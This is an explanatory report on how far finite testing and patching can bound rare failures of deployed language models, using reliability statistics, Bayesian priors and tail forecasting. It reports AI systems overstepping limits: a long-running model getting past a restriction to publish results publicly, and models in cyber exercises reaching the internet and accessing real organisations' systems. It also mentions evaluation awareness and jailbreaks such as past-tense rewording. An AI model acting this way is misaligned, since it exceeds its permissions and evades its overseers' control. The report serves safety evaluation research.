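# What finite testing can show about an AI system in open-ended use, and why rare failures survive safety patches

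## Tests, deployment and patches: the terms of the problem

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies release such models as general-purpose assistants. Before a release, the company runs the model on a set of trial prompts and checks its answers for harmful, false or forbidden behaviour. After the release, people use it for whatever they like. This report examines how much evidence a good result on the trial prompts provides about that later use, and how much the evidence improves when the company repairs each failure that turns up.

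### How a model reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and, when it makes mistakes, adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The model's response to a parent asking about a fever is a by-product of these adjustments, not of a rule someone wrote, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

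Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate, or score its own answers and strengthen the behaviour that earned high scores. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make behaviour safer, for example by rewarding refusals to help with a weapon. Because it also works through examples and scores, it gives the model tendencies rather than fixed rules. It can also reward loopholes, which are behaviours that earn a high score but defeat its purpose. The software usually draws each next word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a sound answer one time and a bad one another time.

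Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. The test prompts are rarely a representative sample of ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's test suites as a mix of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and prompts from real traffic, which developers pick because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. The developer then builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access, other tools, and input and output filters. After releasing the product, the developer monitors its use and updates it. A safety patch is an update made in response to a known failure. It may be more safety training, a new standing instruction or a new filter.

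### Failures, faults and rates

A hypothetical pharmacy chain puts such an assistant on its website, where parents ask how much children's paracetamol to give. The right dose depends on the child's weight, and the assistant handles weights in kilograms well. But when a parent types "she's 30" and means pounds, it sometimes reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the correct dose.

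A failure is a single occasion on which the system does something its developers count as unacceptable, such as recommending an overdose to a parent. A fault is a lasting tendency to fail in a certain set of situations. Here the fault is the tendency to misread a weight in pounds when the unit isn't given, and it exists even when nobody triggers it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) draws this distinction for computing in general. It defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, and traces it back to a fault, which is dormant while it causes no error in the system's state. It also counts it as a failure when the system meets its specification but the specification was inadequate. This applies to the pharmacy if nobody there wrote down that the assistant must ask for the unit.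 In ordinary software an engineer can often point to the faulty line. A language model has no such line, so engineers have to describe its faults by the situations in which it fails.

The failure rate is the share of uses that end in a given kind of failure. If one question in fifty gives a weight in pounds without stating the unit, and the assistant misreads one in twenty of those, the failure rate is one in a thousand. The rate depends on how often the situation arises and how often the system fails when it does, and only the second is a property of the model.

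The first belongs to the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that arise in real use. If the chain opens shops in the United States and half of all questions now use pounds, the failure rate rises 25-fold, to one in forty, even though the model hasn't changed. The test distribution is the mix of situations from which testers draw their cases. Suppose the testers were pharmacists in Lyon who wrote 500 questions, all in kilograms. Coverage is the share of the deployment distribution that the tests represent, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Before the American expansion, the Lyon questions could cover up to 98% of it, but all of these overdoses occur in the other 2%.

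After a complaint, the pharmacy adds a safety patch, an instruction to ask for the unit when a parent gives a weight without one. The patch should stop the failures that prompted it, and it may well help the British parent who thinks in stones, since it names no particular unit. It does nothing for a parent who gives only an age. The assistant then guesses the weight, which is a separate fault that nobody has complained about yet. Patches can also do harm. Avižienis and colleagues class repair as a form of fault removal, but they treat all maintenance as further development, which can introduce new faults.

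### What makes deployment open-ended

The pharmacy could replace the free text box with a form, using two menus for weight and unit, and then test every combination. The inputs to a general-purpose assistant can't be listed this way. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 strings of twenty words, and although most are nonsense, there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Testing a sample would be enough if similar inputs reliably produced similar behaviour. They often do, but not always. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round safety training.

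The mix of inputs also changes over time. OpenAI analysed ChatGPT accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. New functions lead to new uses, and OpenAI reports that multimedia work is now the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues list world events, seasons, and new third-party tools and connectors as other causes of drift. A test set drawn from conversations in the spring won't include questions about a tool released that summer.

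Longer tasks also give rare failures more chances to occur. An agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal through a series of actions with tools, may make hundreds of tool calls in one job. If it went wrong on one step in 10,000, independently each time, a job of 300 steps would contain an error about 3% of the time. Long jobs can also fail in ways that no single step shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. After about an hour's work, it got past a restriction and published them on a public website, because the instructions of the benchmark it was working on asked for that. Earlier models had given up at the restriction. In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable on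 its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures.

### Thousands of tests, billions of uses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or some 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, users send as many messages as a thousand-prompt test set contains in about a thirtieth of a second. Traffic has probably grown since. OpenAI's finance chief, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*, put the company's reach in July 2026 at more than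 a billion active users and two million businesses.

Developers can run much larger tests than these, and some do. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Even if each counts as one test, the total is less than a thousandth of one day's ChatGPT messages. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If such a failure occurred once in 10 million messages, it would have happened 250 times a day in ChatGPT's 2025 traffic.

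### Three ways to miss a failure

The simplest reason tests miss failures is that there are too few test cases. If the Lyon pharmacists had drawn their 500 questions fairly from real use, including questions that use pounds, a failure rate of one in a thousand would produce half a failure on average, and more often than not they would see none. Jones and colleagues isolate this effect by assuming that tests and real use come from exactly the same distribution. Failures still slip through because there are far more uses than tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same work, illustrates this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training. Thousands of attempts in an evaluation may all fail, and the technique may still succeed somewhere in a million attempts after release.

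Testers can also have many cases but the wrong ones. The pharmacy could test a million questions in kilograms and learn nothing about questions in pounds. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can cause the same problem. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test is a situation that does not occur in real use.

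In the remaining case, the failure happens during testing and nobody recognises it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a clear example. The company had been giving its Claude models exercises in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of these exercises. In six of them, a model had reached the open internet through a connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic attributes them more to a badly configured test than to the models' alignment, which may be fair. But the transcripts had been available all along, and people identified all three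 incidents within two days once they started looking.

The remedies are largely different, so it matters which of these has happened. Adding cases from the same source helps only if there were too few. Williams and colleagues argue that if a developer tests on a representative sample of real conversations, coverage largely reduces to a question of sample size and one of auditing, meaning whether the checks are sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in the data. Their own rates come from a second model that grades the answers, so they leave out any misbehaviour the grader fails to detect.

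### The argument in six premises

With these terms in hand, the case for doubting that testing and patching are enough can be laid out step by step.

1. Tests sample finitely many situations.
2. Deployment holds more situations than the tests do, and situations of other kinds.
3. Some of the untested situations produce failures.
4. A patch repairs the failures found, and whatever else the repair generalises to.
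5. So some failures remain whose rate testing alone cannot bound tightly.
6. Where a single failure is intolerable, the developer needs evidence of another kind.

A test set is finite, and comparing its size with traffic figures is enough to show that deployment involves more cases. The claim that deployment also involves different kinds of cases is empirical, and the evidence for it is good, since uses and tools visibly change after a test set is fixed.

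The claim that untested situations produce failures is also empirical. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's long-running model failed in limited internal use in ways the evaluations had not caught. But a system could in principle behave perfectly everywhere outside its tests, so the claim has to be checked for each model.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, about how far a patch's effects extend. If teaching the pharmacy's assistant about pounds also corrected every other way it misreads quantities, a few rounds of repair might remove all the faults, and the argument would be much weaker. Only experiments can settle how far repairs generalise, and the early evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues warn that safety measures added after initial training may not hold across all inputs, and note that a prompt in a language uncommon in the training data can sometimes bypass them.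 OpenAI, however, paused access to its long-running model, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a job. It found that progress on those evaluations carried over to safer behaviour in real use. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the period was short and the group of users small.

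The fifth step mixes the two sorts of claim. Statistics determines how tight a bound a clean test can give, but whether any failures remain depends on the two premises before this step. The conclusion is about what anyone can know. A failure rate that testing cannot bound tightly may still be very low, or even zero.

The last premise involves a value judgement. A pharmacy might reasonably accept an assistant that errs less often than its staff do. But a low average error rate seems insufficient when a failure could kill thousands of people, because, as Jones and colleagues remark, a single such failure can be catastrophic. The difficulty is older than language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* notes that software in the most critical roles should come with a rigorous demonstration that it meets its numerical reliability targets, but usually does not.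 For AI systems, Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The strongest candidate for another kind of evidence is a guarantee, a claim proved from stated assumptions that covers every case in a defined class, including untested ones.

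## What a series of tests without a failure proves

If a developer runs n test cases and finds no failure, how much this rules out depends on how likely a flawed system would be to pass the same tests by luck, which is simple to calculate.

### From a clean run to an upper limit

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. Then the probability that all n uses go well is (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses on average, 10,000 tests have a 63% chance of catching a failure. In the other 37% of cases, the developer would see no failures, even though the system will fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

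The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of n clean tests, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%, the conventional threshold for calling a result implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
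| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.3 million | 2.3 in a million | 2,300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The first row matches the size of the Lyon pharmacists' test, and the third roughly matches the ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues analysed. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes relatively few extra tests, since the limit is then only about 4.6/n, but each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many tests without a failure. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

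Drug safety relies on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Under regulatory guidance, companies use it to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, and the paper warns that the result can overstate how common they are. This can happen when 3/n is treated as an estimate, because it is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

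The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run this long without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to state how likely each possible rate was before the tests began.

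### The odds on the next billion uses

Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believes beforehand. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by (1 − p)^n and rescales it, which gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m over that density gives the chance that the next m uses are all clean:

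(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next use also succeeds is 10,001 in 10,002. The chance that the next 10,000 uses all succeed is just over 1 in 2, and for the next billion it is about 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same result for running time. If a program has run for a time t0 without failing, and the observer starts from a kind of complete ignorance, the chance that it survives a further time t is t0/(t + t0). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a further billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

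A uniform prior assumes more ignorance than people really have. It gives a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time, and no company releases a product believing that. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own prior is rather unrealistic, so they also work backwards. They ask what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer must already put that chance at 45.8%, so the test raises it by only 4.2 percentage points.

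The same thing happens with a language model. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model never produces a certain failure, and thinks that otherwise it does so once in a billion uses. A model with the fault would pass 10,000 tests with probability 0.99999, so after such a result the assessor should be only 90.00009% sure. Three billion clean tests would raise the figure to 99.4%. When the number of tests is small relative to the requirement, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assessor's prior belief.

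The source of the prior is therefore important. A company might cite its record of always producing safe models with its methods. Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula above to this argument, counting each past product as one trial. Ten successes out of ten give the eleventh product an 11 in 12 chance of success. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in important ways. Adding a good record to a long test without failures improves the result, but not dramatically.

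Zhao and colleagues try to keep unjustified beliefs out of the calculation with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few claims that they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior gives the most pessimistic answer while still fitting those claims. This protects against an over-optimistic choice of prior, but the claims themselves still need evidence.

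### Life testing, and the exception for slow systems

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10^-9. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years. To support the requirement at 95% confidence, all 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of testing would rarely allow more than ten copies.

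Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely. The required testing depends on the number of inputs a system receives during its mission, and a tester may be able to supply those inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second still needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. The expected test time falls to 31.7 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 1.32 years for one input a day, and 16 days for one a month. But they add that the tester can't choose how often the system receives inputs in service, that slower systems usually take longer over each input, and that someone has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

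Language models fit the exception in some respects. Copies are identical, and a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once without waiting for real users. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of about 2.5 billion messages a day, three billion test messages would take about 29 hours. If computing were the only constraint, a company of that size could bound a failure rate at one in a billion messages.

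But a widely used model also receives real inputs very quickly. If the developer wants no more than one expected failure in a year's traffic of N messages, the failure rate must be no higher than 1/N. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3N tests without a failure, or three years' traffic. Running tests in parallel gives the developer no advantage, because the deployed model also runs in parallel on the same kind of chips. Long agent jobs are even harder to test. Three billion one-hour jobs would take about 340,000 years of machine time, and each needs a convincing simulation of the websites and tools the agent would use.

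Judging the answers is probably the tighter constraint. A person who spent one minute on each of three billion replies would need about 25,000 working years. So another program has to do most of the judging, and the developer has to trust that program too.

### Thirty years of argument over statistical testing

Littlewood and Strigini argued that even if engineers built extremely reliable software, they wouldn't know it until the product had seen a very large amount of use. They accepted that such reliability may be possible, and pointed to the American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They criticised the aviation standards of the day for accepting good development practice when nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate, and preferred to design the surrounding system to rely less on the software.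 British nuclear guidelines took this approach by ruling out any assumption that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Two decades on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. But faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment, and about the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right, now mattered more than the number of tests. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and changes with technology.

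Some critics reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that the usual statistical model is fundamentally flawed for software, and that nearly 30 years of good service showed the aviation development standard to be sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) replied in *Letter to the Editor* that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a vague statistical argument. They agreed that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 in advance. But many safety-critical systems have more modest targets. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the software of the primary protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this target.

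The reply seems right to measure each claim against its own target. By the 3/n rule, supporting the Sizewell figure at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure; 99% confidence takes about 4,600. A language-model developer can run that many in an afternoon, but it is harder to make a chatbot's tests as informative as a reactor's. A reactor's protection system has one narrow job, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the demands on it are plausibly independent, because a year may pass between them, and that its failure probability should stay roughly constant for some time. Independence and a constant failure probability are both harder to achieve with a chatbot.

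### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Safety test sets often contain many versions of the same question. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a suite of 11,167 cases, with 3,867 independent base prompts and 7,300 attack variants. If a model passed every case and all the cases were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 2.7 in 10,000. If the variants added nothing new, the limit would be 7.8 in 10,000, nearly three times as high. The right limit is presumably somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from the total number of cases.

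A few samples per prompt can be enough to estimate a model's average failure rate, but not to identify reliably which prompts are safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, running each prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. The average share of unsafe answers went from 7.50% to 7.54% for one model and stayed at 0.63% for the other. But among prompts with no unsafe answer in five tries, 16.0% for the first model and 3.8% for the second produced at least one in 150. After five safe answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on a prompt's failure rate is still 45%.

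*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that testing with three answers per prompt gave false reassurance. Several models showed no failure on a large majority of prompts, but even three independent answers without a failure leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 63% on a prompt's failure rate. The models ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next word, so the three answers probably repeated each other and provided even less evidence.

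If test results may not be independent, additional successes can eventually lower justified confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and who needs to show a rate below one in 10,000. The assessor also suspects that successes may come in long streaks. As tests without a failure accumulate, justified confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes suggests that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because they are evidence against strong correlation between the results.

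Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the assessor has reason to think the system may be free of faults, but it still has a ceiling. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor with a prior belief of 70% in perfection and 10% in streaks stays below 87.5% confidence, however long the clean run. They consider perfection plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for the machine learning in a self-driving car, and a language model seems much more like the latter.

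The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the tested version of the software. Strictly, every update to a model sets n back to zero. Zhao and colleagues show how an assessor can carry some evidence across an update, given grounds for a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. The old tests can't provide those grounds, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

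An unrepresentative sample weakens the conclusion more than a small one does. If n tests cover a share c of real use and none fails, they limit the failure rate only within that share. In the rest, the rate could be as high as 100%, so the overall limit is roughly c × 3/n + (1 − c). The Lyon pharmacists covered at most 98% of questions. With 500 tests and no failures, their limit is about 2.6%, and with a million it is still about 2%. Littlewood and Strigini, in their reply to Daniels and Tudor, call this kind of sampling error a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. That is fair for a system whose inputs engineers can list, such as calendar dates, but the mistake is much harder to avoid with a general-purpose assistant.

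The judge can also miss failures. If it notices only a fraction d of them, n clean verdicts limit the failure rate to 3/(d × n), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the limit. If the judge cannot detect one kind of failure, clean verdicts set no limit on the rate of that kind. The automatic verdicts of the suite in *Thomson* were not calibrated against human judgement, and the judge model was also one of the models under test. Medical reviewers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied.

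### How rare is rare enough

A single failure rate can mix very different harms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this problem using a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can brake for no reason or fail to brake in danger. If the log records both only as failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. ISO 26262, the main car-safety standard, accounts for such differences by rating each hazard on its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control the outcome.

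Some failures are mild, such as the pharmacy's assistant giving the wrong closing time. If this error never appears in 10,000 representative tests, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If parents ask about opening hours a million times a year, up to 300 of them may find the pharmacy closed. The chain would probably accept that, and could reasonably have stopped testing sooner.

Suppose a general-purpose assistant gives someone the missing step for a weapon that kills thousands. The same 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 300,000 such answers in a billion uses. Aviation bases its safety requirement on the risk across the whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that one catastrophic failure per billion hours amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Suppose society would tolerate one weapon disaster a century from an assistant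 with ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, or about 90 trillion messages a century. If every harmful answer led to a disaster, the developer would need as many clean tests as the assistant gets messages in three centuries.

Most harmful answers would not lead to a disaster, because few people who ask could carry out an attack. If one in 10,000 did, a figure invented here for illustration, the tolerable failure rate would rise to about one in nine billion messages, and the number of tests needed without a failure would fall to eleven days' traffic. The requirement therefore depends heavily on that figure. Testing the model cannot reveal the real one, which depends on who is asking and what other obstacles they face.

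## Forecasting failures rarer than the test set can show

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Because a model's answers vary at random, a prompt that passed once might have failed on another try. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant would recommend an overdose in 4 of every 100 answers to one question, and in 1 of every billion answers to another. It would probably pass a single test on either question, but it would be much closer to failing on the first. By measuring how close the model comes to failing, testers can try to forecast failures far rarer than the 3/n rule could exclude.

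### Measuring a near miss

Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a single response to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. If an assistant answers the same question 1,000 times and recommends an overdose in 36 answers, the question's elicitation probability is about 0.036. A tester who asked it only once would have about a 96% chance of seeing a safe answer.

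Repeating each prompt is the obvious way to measure this, but it takes many repeats when the probability is small. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, put about 225 safety prompts to four models and collected 20 to 100 answers per prompt, depending on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The longer runs revealed substantial differences between models that did not appear with three answers per prompt. In a separate calibration run with 100 answers per prompt, 5.5% of answers failed at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The average at temperature zero can't show that behaviour was unstable, because it would be the same if 5.5% of the prompts failed every time, though Broadwater takes those failures as a sign of instability.

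Finding the probability of a fixed piece of text takes much less computation, only a single pass through the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a chosen reply gives the exact probability of that reply, even if it is one in a trillion and the model has never written it. But this covers only one wording, and the assistant could recommend the same overdose in thousands of other sentences.

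### Extending the line

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and most of the interesting ones are close to zero. The score spreads them over the whole number line, so that 0.011 becomes −1.51, 0.036 becomes −1.20 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. Any score a forecast produces converts back to a valid probability.

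They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should score at least as high as the top score, and about one in 100 at least as high as the tenth. S is the share of prompts that score above a given value. On a graph of log S against the score, the ten points often lie close to a straight line, log S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

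The forecast extends this line to rarer prompts. If Q is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that score, and so:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is p = e^(−e^(−Q)). Jones and colleagues' last equation for Q has a minus sign before b, presumably a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the line above. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus.

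Suppose the pharmacy tests 1,000 questions, and the highest elicitation probability is 0.036 and the tenth highest is 0.011. The tenth highest is also roughly the highest that a test of only 100 questions would show. A line through these two points has a = −7.55 and b = −15.97. For 100,000 questions, log n is 11.51, so Q is −0.59 and p is about 0.16. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 0.97.) The same line gives the other values in the table.

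| Number of questions | −log p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.51 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 2.45 | 0.086 |
| 100,000 | 1.81 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 0.737. The pharmacy should therefore expect 100,000 questions to include one that produces an overdose about one time in six, even though no question in the test did so more than 4% of the time.

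Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in big samples approximately follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, one of the three, log S is very nearly a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern. They support the assumption with data and an analogy to how a model's errors shrink during training, but nobody has proved it for language models. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the tails of several common distributions, including the normal, are not straight in this sense.

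The same line can also be read in reverse to find the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Combined with the measured probabilities, it gives the chance of at least one failure when every prompt is run once. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

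Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions. The team split the queries into small evaluation sets and much larger sets standing in for deployment. They used a small set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each large set, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. In most of these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, so they could compute its probability directly.

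Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tried, the figure was 72%. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The straight line underestimated it 34% of the time, so its errors were more often overestimates. In forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a threshold that none had reached in the test, the straight line was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, and the baseline by a factor of thousands.

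A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary use. The team sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term from the instructions. In some cases, no query in the evaluation set had an elicitation probability above 0.5, but one in the larger set did. An ordinary test would have given no warning of this, while the forecasts predicted it 75% of the time.

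The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under 100,000 different standing instructions of the kind a business might write. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The team notes that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

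None of these experiments extended the line by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but checking the result would take close to a billion queries. The line is also fitted to ten scores from one test set, so an unlucky sample can change its slope.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

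A forecast is only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities behind it, and plain sampling is a slow way to estimate them when the target is any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

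Their faster method is importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered copy of the model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the altered copy gives it once in 10. The tester counts each such answer from the copy as one ten-thousandth of a failure, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. In 1,000 samples the answer turns up about 100 times, which adds up to about one hundredth of a failure. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives about one in 100,000, the original model's rate.

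Angell and colleagues make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. They add the average difference to the model's activity as it writes, which pushes it towards harmful answers. If they push too hard, the copy writes things the original almost never would, and the corrected estimate becomes erratic. So they blend the copy's word choices with the original's, or have the original write everything after the first few tokens, and tune these settings on a tenth of the questions.

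The method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the team could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. But they could check the method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so some of their smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion, are not independently confirmed. The copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the original can give, a limited number of samples will probably miss that type and the estimate will be too low.

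Rewording a question made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who has measured one wording precisely therefore knows little about the next user's wording. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases did predict the worst risk among the other 70% well, but this was a fairly easy test, because a random split leaves almost every question with paraphrases in both groups.

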